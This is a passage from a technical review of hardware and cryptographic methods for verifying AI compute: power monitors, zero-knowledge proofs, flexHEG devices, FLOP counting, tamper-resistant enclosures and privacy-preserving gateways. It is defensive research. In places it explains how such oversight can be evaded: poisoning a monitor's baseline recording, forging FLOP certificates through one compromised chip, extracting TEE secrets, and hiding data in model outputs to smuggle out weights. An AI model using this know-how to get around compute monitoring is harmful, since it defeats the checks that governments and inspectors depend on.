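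On one H200 running a small model, the method caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would need to combine evidence from many chips before anyone investigated.

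Kimpson also found that the monitor can be defeated if training gets into the recording of declared work, which the verifier uses to decide how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. When 18 five-second samples of training got into a recording of 340 samples, detection of one disguised run fell to zero, with no sign that anything was wrong. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so testing it with such training did not reveal the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the original recording closely, and probably repeat it whenever the operator declared a new kind of work.

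Neither experiment covers a cluster of chips training a large model together. Network taps would be most useful for such clusters. They copy some of the data passing between chips or servers, and the verifier could check whether that data fits the declared job. Baker and colleagues think taps could be added to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. The guarantee processor in flexHEG designs is a more ambitious version of this idea.

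Taps and confidential computing conflict. If the chips encrypt their links, as Blackwell chips can, a tap reveals only how much data passes and when, unless the owner shares the keys. The volume still helps distinguish training across pods from serving text, which needs far less bandwidth.

Power sensors and replay complement each other. Replay can confirm that a declared job is genuine but can't show what the chips did the rest of the time. Power sensors can show whether the declared jobs account for all the energy the data centre used. A developer might try to account for the extra energy by declaring deliberately wasteful work, so the verifier would also need a good estimate of how fast an efficient version of that work should run.

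### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust chips, sensors or a shared cluster. It lets a developer prove the result of a specified calculation on secret data without revealing the data. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a hash-like fingerprint of them, then attaches a proof to the result. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less.

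Producing it is the problem. The developer has to translate the whole calculation into equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. GPUs are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, which suits neural networks but not these proofs. Xia and colleagues ran several current systems on Nvidia A100s and measured the cost for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Calculation proved | Time to produce the proof | Compared with the calculation itself |
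|---|---|---|
| One layer of inference, 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds | 341 times |
| One layer of inference, 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 249 times |
| One fine-tuning step, 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 times |
| One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |

The fine-tuning steps used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it changes only a small set of added weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which introduced the system Xia and colleagues tested, reported similar times of 122–249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each of those steps used a single training example, whereas real training processes large batches.

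If proving a computation takes 5,000 times as much compute as running it, proving a full training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 16 million H100s for a year. Proving a random sample of just 299 segments out of 10,000 would still take about 150 times as much compute as the training itself. These figures are rough, since nobody has measured the overhead for full-scale training, but they show that such proofs are far from practical for now.

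Inference proofs are much closer to being practical. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, which is fast enough for a conversation. However, a provider can choose the weights of a large model so that it behaves like a much smaller one, and the proof will still be valid because the provider did run the declared model.

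*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then runs the test and proves the score. For the main operations, this took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image classifier.

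The work this approach requires does not depend on how long the training lasted, which makes it attractive for rules about what a model can do. It cannot enforce a limit on training compute or a ban on certain data, because the proof does not cover how the model was trained. The developer also chooses which weights to commit to, and could submit a harmless model while using another. An auditor could catch this by comparing the committed weights with the hashes that the chips logged, but would then have to trust the chips again.

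## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Each mechanism described so far suits a particular kind of rule, so whoever orders it must know in advance which rule it is for. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a small programmable computer beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, so that the parties to an agreement could choose the rules later.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware to check whether rival states are keeping agreed rules on AI. A government will hesitate to restrict its own AI developers unless it knows that its rivals are doing the same, but each side also wants to protect its secrets. An inspector whom both sides trusted could examine everything and report only whether each side had kept the rules. The major powers have no such inspector and would find it extremely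 hard to agree on one, so the hardware would do the job instead.

### From a memo to the ARIA report

The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set out two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo proposed a secure processor, the data connections it needs to judge a computation, tamper detection, and a power source that works when the chip is unplugged. The goal was convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

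Petrie, Aarne and colleagues assessed the idea against 18 objectives in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, dated 23 August 2024. They were confident that engineers could build some version, but uncertain whether it would withstand attack by a state. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. Two of the interim report's four authors, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, gave ARIA as their affiliation, so these assessments come from the concept's supporters and not from outside reviewers.

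In the 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, nevertheless gave up much of the original vision. Dalrymple had imagined chips that enforce internationally agreed rules entirely on their own, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. In the talk *flexHEG* in February 2025, Dalrymple still required that no future firmware update could turn the device against its owner's privacy. Two months later, the report's judgement was that key parts of the vision were infeasible for early versions. A chip cannot tell whether someone searching for software flaws wants to fix or exploit them, and nobody could justify trusting an untried device enough to do without inspections. Petrie and colleagues therefore widened the term to include devices that only verify claims and leave enforcement to governments.

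### Requirements, costs and the 2027 target

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the ARIA report, lists 25 requirements for the device. The device must be able to run general-purpose programs, read the AI chip's data, keep accurate time and control the chip's use. It must also fit ordinary racks and cooling systems, work with several makes of chip, rarely raise false alarms and require little change to how developers work.

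Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required the device, and 20% if it had high-level political support. For a $1 billion data centre, that is $10–20 million, $50 million or $200 million.

Proponents want flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies planned enormous data centres for 2025–2030, and AI developers may still be using the same buildings and chips after that. If flexHEGs arrived late, much of the hardware they were meant to govern would already be installed without them.

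### What the guarantee processor can read

The small computer beside the AI chip is called the guarantee processor, though the interim report called it a secure processor. It can be much simpler than the AI chip, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the chip maker's trade secrets, so rival states can audit it more easily.

The guarantee processor could draw on five kinds of evidence. The AI chip's memory contains the model weights and intermediate results. Its instructions show which operations it should perform, and its network traffic shows how it shares work with other chips. Performance counters and power readings can be checked against the other three, so an owner trying to deceive the processor would have to falsify all five consistently.

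To reach a verdict from this evidence, Petrie and Aarne recommend research on what they call dynamic compute graphs. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, for example that the chip has multiplied two blocks of memory and stored the result in a third. The guarantee processor recomputes a random portion of the results to check the declarations. Linked in order, the verified declarations show how the chips produced a model, and no one has to send the details to a regulator.

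Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck about 0.5% of the work. These checks would face the same rounding differences that complicate replay. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip's declarations would amount to 10 kB per second, so a full record of a run on 100,000 chips would grow by 1 GB per second. No single device could store that record for long, so each would have to reduce it to what the rule requires.

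### The interlock in the data path

The interlock is a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. It can copy what passes through for the guarantee processor to examine, or block it. The guarantee processor therefore doesn't have to rely on reports from other components, as it would if it could only observe from outside that path. The interlock works even if nobody outside the chip maker understands the AI chip's internal design.

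The interlock can also encrypt the links between chips. Because the guarantee processor controls key exchange, it has a reliable record of which chips belong to the cluster.

The closer the interlock is to the chip's core, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 simple operations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so protecting its NVLink traffic would use

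900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of its computing power. The same calculation for other paths gives:

| Data path | Speed | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby AI chips | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe, to the server and the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

If these shares translated directly into cost, protecting NVLink would exceed the 1–2% allowance for ordinary cases, and protecting the memory path would exceed the 5% allowance for regulation, though dedicated circuits should be more efficient. Nvidia has since added NVLink encryption to Blackwell for its own customers, but a rival state would still want a processor it could audit to control the keys.

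The interlock adds little overhead on the slowest data path, which is one reason to build it into the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, handle up to 100 GB/s and can read an AI chip's memory directly. Companies other than the chip maker can also supply the card. Amazon uses its own cards in Nvidia's racks, and its Nitro system already relies on network cards to keep customers' workloads apart. An outside team could therefore develop a flexHEG card without waiting for a new AI chip, although large cloud companies would have to replace some of their own network and encryption systems to use it.

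The weakness of this design is that the network card misses data that GPUs exchange by other routes. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, for example, 72 Blackwell GPUs exchange data over NVLink, while the network cards carry traffic between racks. The interlock would control data entering and leaving the rack, but could monitor the work inside only by reading the GPUs' memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings, because they pass through several other components. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked outside devices from reading GPU memory.

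### Four versions, from new chips to software

The card is one of several ways to add flexHEG functions. Petrie and Aarne compare four broad options:

| Version | What changes | Security | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | The AI chip or its circuit board | Strongest, because signals can stay inside the chip | Slowest, and existing chips miss out |
| Retrofitted | An added or replaced part, such as a network card | Depends heavily on the enclosure, since an owner may be able to detach the part | Faster, with less help from the chip maker |
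| Firmware | Programs on processors already in the hardware | Hard to alter remotely, but a well-timed voltage pulse can defeat some start-up checks | Fast if manufacturers cooperate |
| Software | Programs on the server's CPU, inside a trusted execution environment | Weakest against physical attack | Fastest |

The software version can produce evidence about the programs an operator runs with it, but the operator can also run programs without it. It can therefore support verification but cannot enforce a rule. That may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to keep its own staff and government from noticing a major effort to break the system, but between states it would be a stopgap at best.

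Software is still a sensible place to start, because developers can use it to test automated checks before the hardware exists. The firmware version could add enforcement through licences that a regulator would renew only after seeing evidence that the owner had followed the rules.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ FLOP. A licence on each chip cannot enforce this, because no chip knows what the others contributed. Petrie and Aarne's solution is for every interlock to keep a table with a separate entry for each chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds:

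1. The owner switches the chip off and on to erase its memory. The interlock creates a new session ID for the chip and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock raises the chip's own entry as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole table.
4. The receiving interlock adds any entries it lacks. Where both tables have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the larger number.

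The total for any result is the sum of the entries:

*N* = Σₛ max(*n*ₛ, *m*ₛ)

Here *n*ₛ is the receiver's existing count for source *s*, and *m*ₛ is the count that has just arrived.

Keeping the entries separate prevents double-counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A receives a table with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own entry, so it adds only B's and gets the correct total of 3,000. If A then performs another 500 FLOP and sends the result to B, B updates A's entry to 2,500 and the total becomes 3,500.

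An interlock could start sending a long message before the chip had finished computing it, which would make the attached count too low. To prevent this, the interlock adds an allowance for the remaining work and stops the message if the chip exceeds that allowance.

Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a table for a million chips takes up about 28 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small beside the gigabytes that AI chips usually exchange. But if the chips sent 1,000 short messages a second, the tables alone would use 28% of the bandwidth of a 100 GB/s network card. Some devices could reduce this overhead by combining the counts for whole groups of chips.

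The harder problem is data from outside. A developer could export a half-trained model, bring it back disguised as training data and start again from zero. One defence is to have an auditor inspect the data and sign its hash. Another is to make outside data wait. The device might accept a file only if its hash had appeared in a public record three months earlier. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under a 10²⁶ limit would then need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.)

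They also suggest that a delay of a few seconds might stop someone from secretly combining several simultaneous runs. That seems too optimistic, because the participants in the Covenant-72B run computed for about 20 minutes between exchanges, and a few seconds would hardly have slowed them. Their updates were large, though, and the proposed device would also record how much unexplained data came in. A strict limit on that amount looks like a better defence than the delay.

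Even a perfect table would omit some work. If a chip generates thousands of reasoning examples for training and passes on only the successful ones, the count may leave out the computation used on the failed ones. The entries are also only as accurate as the counters, instructions or power readings used to produce them.

When training ends, the device can sign a certificate that the run used less than a certain number of FLOP, so the verifier does not need to learn the exact figure.

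### How several states would change a rule

The guarantee processor accepts a new set of rules only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. It computes a hash of the new firmware, checks each signature against a stored list of public keys, and ignores duplicates. An update can also change the list of parties or the value of *k*. Dalrymple suggests that one country or a small group could start the system and use these updates to bring in others later without building new hardware.

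*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the ARIA report, describes a simple arrangement in which the approvers are a small number of major states or blocs, all of which must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the owner has not installed a valid successor by then, the chip locks.

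Expiry dates stop an owner from avoiding a new rule indefinitely by never installing it, but the owner can still ignore it until the old version expires. Dalrymple proposed updates perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A one-way link would carry the updates into data centres that send nothing out. But if the rules also expired that quickly, a short interruption at the approvers' end could stop every chip.

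Suppose there are three approvers and one rejects a proposed change. The old rules stay in force, and the other two can sign an extension that keeps the chips running. If two of the three refuse to extend, every chip locks when the rules expire. Any two approvers could therefore threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third.

Letting a single approver sign extensions would remove that threat but make cheating easier. A state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips attest which version they are running, though a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost. They also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which could prevent the approver from signing two conflicting versions. They leave the details of both proposals to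 further research.

Voting is an alternative to unanimity. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto in practice, because a majority could otherwise write rules that slow down one country's chips. The drawback of a veto is that the approver most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules can be.

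A permanent "baseline ruleset" could make disagreements less dangerous by letting the chip still run small jobs or approved models after its other rules expired. But nobody could force owners to install a fix for a flaw in the baseline, and early versions of the device probably would not have a baseline ruleset.

### Prototypes and remaining work

The flexHEG reports describe early hardware built for modest aims. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues mentioned a proof of concept that others were building from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, with most of the cost going to the AI processor. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that used high-resolution power measurements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, held a grant round for prototypes in 2024.

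In later experiments on single H200s, power measurements were often enough to recognise training. But a power meter is outside the data path, so it cannot encrypt traffic, block a forbidden computation or count FLOP across multiple chips.

By late 2026, some parts needed for a fuller version were commercial products, including programmable network cards and chips with encrypted links. The main pieces missing in the 2025 plan were an auditable guarantee processor, a suitable enclosure and reliable checks on arbitrary computations. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for these projects add up to at least 52–92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results, and they put the cost of a major outside effort at $10–100 million. They thought deployment could follow in two to four years if integration went smoothly, so 2027 was the optimistic end of their range.

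### Objections and replies

A flexHEG needs a trustworthy processor, a secure enclosure, a way to translate political agreements into computer programs, and an international body to oversee production. A serious failure in any of them could undermine the rest. Petrie and colleagues accept that the project is technically ambitious and that some rules will never be checkable on a chip, but argue that partial versions would still be useful for protecting model weights, for domestic regulation, and for a few internationally trusted machines on which states could test models. This is a good argument for funding the research but a weaker one for the full system, since none of those uses needs an international set of enforceable rules. Petrie and colleagues also concede that simpler methods may suffice if the main states trust one another enough.

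Putting a device in the path of all traffic could be expensive and slow. Besides moving the interlock to the network card, Petrie and Aarne propose authenticating only a random selection of data blocks. This would probably catch an attacker who altered many blocks but miss one who altered a single block. The method is cheaper, but it leaves the data unencrypted, and they admit that it makes the whole system's security much harder to assess.

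A shared design also gives attackers a single target. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that finds a software flaw, uses it to remove the restrictions on its own chips, and then refuses to sign the patch while its rivals remain bound by the rules. They therefore think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips.

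They support this with a simple model of two rival states. Let *U* be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, *c* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay as long as

*U* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 74%. Quick detection should keep *p* near 50%, but a secret way to unlock thousands of chips would raise it. The result is sensitive to these guesses. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56%. The model also treats losing the race as just as bad as a catastrophe, so it may understate how attractive cheating would be to a real government.

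Another protection is redundancy. Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. A flaw planted by one bloc alone would not let anyone bypass the guarantees. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this design might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. The design would also let either supplier shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. Three processors with a majority vote would reduce that danger, but only if no two suppliers worked together.

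Whoever controls the updates would have great power over AI development. Aarne and Petrie reply that several states would have to approve each update, that enforcement should apply only to specialised AI chips, not personal devices, and that devices used only for verification give governments no new means of coercion. They add that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose controls anyway, and that flexHEGs could make those controls more private and more international.

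Requiring several approvers offers no protection while a single government holds all the signing keys, and Dalrymple thinks the system could begin that way. A device with no forced updates would protect its owner much better, and Petrie and colleagues think this is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea. Governments could then ask the owner to prove compliance with a new rule but could not make the chip enforce it.

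## Protecting the mechanism from tampering and the owner from surveillance

A flexHEG would sit in a data centre owned by the party it is meant to check, as would a chip that answers location pings, checks its own licence or signs a record of its work. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hardware security has usually protected a chip's user from thieves and spies, but here the user may be the attacker. Such an attacker can work in private, spend months on the attack and practise on spare chips.

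The owner also has reason to be suspicious, because a sealed box could send secrets to a foreign government or contain a hidden off switch. A better seal makes either one harder for the owner to detect.

### Proof about the past and promises about the future

O'Gara and colleagues call a design tamper-resistant if it puts an attack beyond the budget of some attackers, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could succeed. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into even the best current enclosures, so designers also have to plan for what happens when someone tries. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps a lasting mark that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive one reacts automatically, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

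Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has already done. Suppose a chip signs a record of its work every month and inspectors visit twice a year. If the chip's enclosure is intact, they can accept the records. If it isn't, they reject the records and the owner has to explain what happened.

A guarantee about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gains control of it. Seals that only show tampering are not enough, because a state that openly leaves a treaty can cut its chips open the same day, when the other parties already know it has left. Protecting secrets also requires a fast response, since finding a broken seal doesn't help once a model's weights have been copied. To protect secrets, however, the device only has to erase its keys and data.

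Tamper evidence is also much closer to practical use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineers would need 2–10 person-years to adapt existing methods, such as the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material. Attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips, in front of cameras, would be much harder.

### An enclosure for existing chips

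A retrofitted enclosure would have a fine mesh of conductive wire in its walls. A circuit would measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. Petrie and Aarne recommend letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by defeating one of them.

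These sensors need power even when the chip is in a crate, so the enclosure needs a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two layers of batteries. Removing the outer battery for servicing would start a countdown on a smaller inner battery, which would trigger the tamper response if nobody replaced the outer one in time.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) reduces the dependence on batteries. Manufacturing leaves tiny irregularities that differ from mesh to mesh, and the device can turn them into a secret key each time it starts. If someone damages the mesh while the power is off, the device can no longer produce the key. But producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose that the circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has the key.

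A chip that loses its signing key can no longer produce credible claims, but it can still compute. To prevent this, designers could encrypt the chip's firmware with the PUF key, so that a damaged chip would not start. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker would then need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to get every disabled chip working again, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

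Permanent disablement avoids this problem. A capacitor in the enclosure could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and this method requires no change to the chip. A more thorough method would spread thousands or millions of one-time switches through the circuitry and set them off together, but manufacturers would have to design these into new chips.

Designers also have to decide how much hardware to put inside each enclosure:

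| Boundary | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The maker can seal it early, and breaking in takes advanced laboratory tools | The seal must let heat through, and data leaving the chip needs encryption |
| Circuit board | Protects the connections between the chip and nearby parts | Each type of board may need its own design |
| Server tray | Can follow standard dimensions, so it is quicker to develop | One repair can expose several chips |
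| Rack | Fast links between its chips stay inside | One break-in exposes dozens of chips |

The options can be combined. A locked rack around sealed chips would make it harder to get laboratory tools anywhere near them.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure needs a cooling system that doesn't give an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. In a liquid-cooled system, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

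Repairs are a bigger obstacle for large enclosures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses Meta's records of training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single sealed chip would fail about once in six years, but a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about once a month. Some failures may need only a restart. For the rest, the rack could contain spare chips. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data.

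False alarms matter most if the response is permanent. Suppose each enclosure triggers by mistake once in 1,000 years on average. A data centre with 100,000 individually sealed chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. That is only 0.1% of the value of its chips, but at one false alarm per enclosure every ten years, the loss would be $300 million a year, or 10%. Sealing whole racks of 72 chips instead would mean fewer false alarms but the same average loss, because each one would destroy 72 chips.

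For verification, the device could erase its keys and wait for an inspector, who could issue new ones after an innocent fault. A guarantee about the future cannot depend on an inspection, since an attacker might never let the inspector in.

### What FIPS 140-3 covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. It has four levels. For physical security, level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and level 3 requires the module to erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. At level 4, the module must detect a break-in from any direction and withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages.

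In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. This is good evidence that enclosures can resist skilled attackers, but the makers publish little about how the enclosures work, and nobody outside government knows how well they would resist an attack by a state.

The standard was also written for a different kind of product. O'Gara and colleagues would extend it to cover the special demands of high-performance chips and to protect better against side channels, which reveal secrets through a device's power use, timing or radio emissions. A certificate for the security module doesn't cover the meters that supply its data, so a level 4 module could work correctly and still sign a false count.

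### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) have much weaker physical protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which researchers with physical access to a server extracted secrets from its processor's TEE. Fixing the underlying weakness requires a change to the processor's hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers have also extracted from both Intel and AMD processors the secrets that prove a machine is genuine, in one AMD case using only software.

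These attacks were on CPUs, but they matter for AI chips too, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a TEE in the server's CPU. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are better protected, since an attacker has to reach them first. That helps reassure a cloud customer worried about outsiders, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the guards work for the company or government the regulator wants to check.

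AI developers may pay for stronger protection for their own reasons. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for guarding valuable models, calls for shielded rack enclosures and AI chips that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. A verifier could use much of the same technology, but would need evidence that the owner had not arranged a secret way around it.

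### Does the attacker have to break every chip?

Defenders can accept that a state will be able to break one chip if it would have to break thousands to achieve its aim. Ansari argues that even very capable states could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time in a specialist laboratory. If so, protection only has to make attacks on that scale too expensive or likely to leave evidence.

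Suppose an attacker needs *N* working chips, pays *c* for each attempt and succeeds with probability *s*. If every failed attempt destroys a chip worth *p*, the expected cost is

*N* × (*c* + (1 − *s*) × *p*) / *s*

Unlocking the 39,000 chips that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month would cost $390 million if each attempt costs $10,000 and every attempt succeeds. If half the attempts fail and each failure destroys a $30,000 chip, the total would be $1.95 billion. At one attempt per workbench per day, 100 workbenches would need about 13 months in the first case and more than two years in the second. By then the chips would be losing much of their value, since O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at around three years.

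The calculation shows why a self-destruct mechanism is worth having, but the $10,000 figure is invented. The argument depends on the real cost per device, which Petrie and Aarne say is hard to estimate. Some evidence suggests that the cost could fall once attackers have a routine. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that modified gaming cards in bulk for use in AI data centres, though those cards had no special protection.

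The argument also depends on detection, which Petrie and Aarne compare to the Biological Weapons Convention. They say the convention made secret violations more costly through surprise inspections. This is a poor precedent, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Ansari's comparison, to nuclear safeguards, is better.

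The argument also depends on each break-in unlocking only one chip. This is roughly true of a stolen signing key if every chip has its own key and a registry lists them all. An owner who used one key for 39,000 chips would appear to have one registered chip doing the work of 39,000. But if the verifier checks only that a reply came from some genuine chip, not which one, a single key can authenticate any number of machines.

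Other attacks need only one compromised device, even with a good registry. A thief can copy a model's weights from a single compromised chip. The scheme for counting FLOP across a flexHEG cluster is also vulnerable to a single compromised device. The owner could pass the finished model to that device, which would discard the attached record of earlier work and sign a certificate with a much lower total. An auditor could expose this by comparing the certificate with the logs of the devices that sent the model, if they kept them.

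Software flaws and factory backdoors are worse because they can affect every chip of the same type. Ansari considers such backdoors the more serious threat from states. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a protective mesh but excluded the security of the assembly chain from its scope.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips, so that discovering how to defeat one would not defeat them all. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* avoids relying on the chip's own protection. It proposes copying network traffic and rerunning random samples of the recorded work, with seals, PUFs and signing keys as additional layers. A stolen key would not be enough to cheat this system, because the false record would also have to match the copied traffic and the results of the rerun. This seems the better approach for a treaty, although it cannot stop a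 chip from computing.

### What the owner has to fear

A hidden backdoor could let someone spy on the owner, switch off the chips or sabotage the work. Petrie and Aarne worry in particular about subtle sabotage, such as errors that slow a rival's research without an obvious cause, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. In 2025, China questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20 for spying on owners or switching off the chips.

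In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials listen in if they established their legal authority. Critics objected to the surveillance and found technical weaknesses, and the chip never came into wide use. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a warning that the public will reject similar schemes that lack strong safeguards.

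Leaks could also defeat the purpose of an agreement. If a monitoring system revealed one developer's new training method, its rivals could copy it and speed up. O'Gara and colleagues think that even the fear of leaks could make developers race harder. Militaries have even more to lose from leaks, but a treaty that exempted their chips would have a loophole.

Remote shutdown also gives whoever controls it power over another country's economy. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their reactors.

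Besides protecting the owner's privacy from future updates, Dalrymple would limit the authority's power over the device. The authority could control only whether a computation runs, and only under rules it has disclosed, so it would have no secret way to shut the device down. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* likewise argues that hardware could remove the need to choose between intrusive oversight and none. Ansari disagrees and sees a basic conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification. Even if a regulator needs to see only a signed certificate, the owner has to be sure that the device sends nothing else.

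### One-way links and a copy for the owner

The simplest way to be sure that a device can't be used to surveil its owner is to let no data leave it. Dalrymple wants every function of a flexHEG, not just rule updates, to work behind a data diode, a link that lets data in but not out. Even a location check could work this way if the device used authenticated satellite signals to find its own position.

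This protects secrets very well, but the device can only enforce rules. It cannot prove anything to an outsider, who would have to trust that it was still working. The diode also doesn't prevent an unwanted shutdown, because the command would arrive in the permitted direction.

Verification needs an outgoing message, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed a way for the owner to check it. Their gateway would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world:

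1. The gateway computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves, and sends only these hashes to the verifier.
2. A passive splitter, an optical part that divides the light in a fibre without processing it, gives the owner an exact copy of that message. The owner can check that it contains the right hashes and nothing more.
3. A device controlled by the owner sends the hashes on at fixed times, so that nobody can hide information in the gaps between them. The verifier has a splitter of its own to check that this device has not altered them.
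4. The verifier can later pick a hash and ask for the data behind it. The owner supplies the data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

Some network traffic contains random numbers, and either side could replace these with a coded message. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

The system's main advantage is that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but the full system still needs testing. It also depends on the data centre having no hidden radio or other way to send data out, so somebody has to monitor the building.

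The design protects the owner better than it protects the verifier. An owner could hide data in the small variations that verifiers have to tolerate when they rerun a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry 0.1 bits of hidden data. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer. Software that reproduces answers exactly would remove most of the room for hidden data.

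### Open designs and independent inspection

A gateway of this kind can show the owner what data leaves the building, but it can't show whether a chip inside contains a hidden off switch. To check for one, the owner needs to know how the chip works. If designers publish the guarantee processor's design, rival states can look for backdoors before anyone builds the processor.

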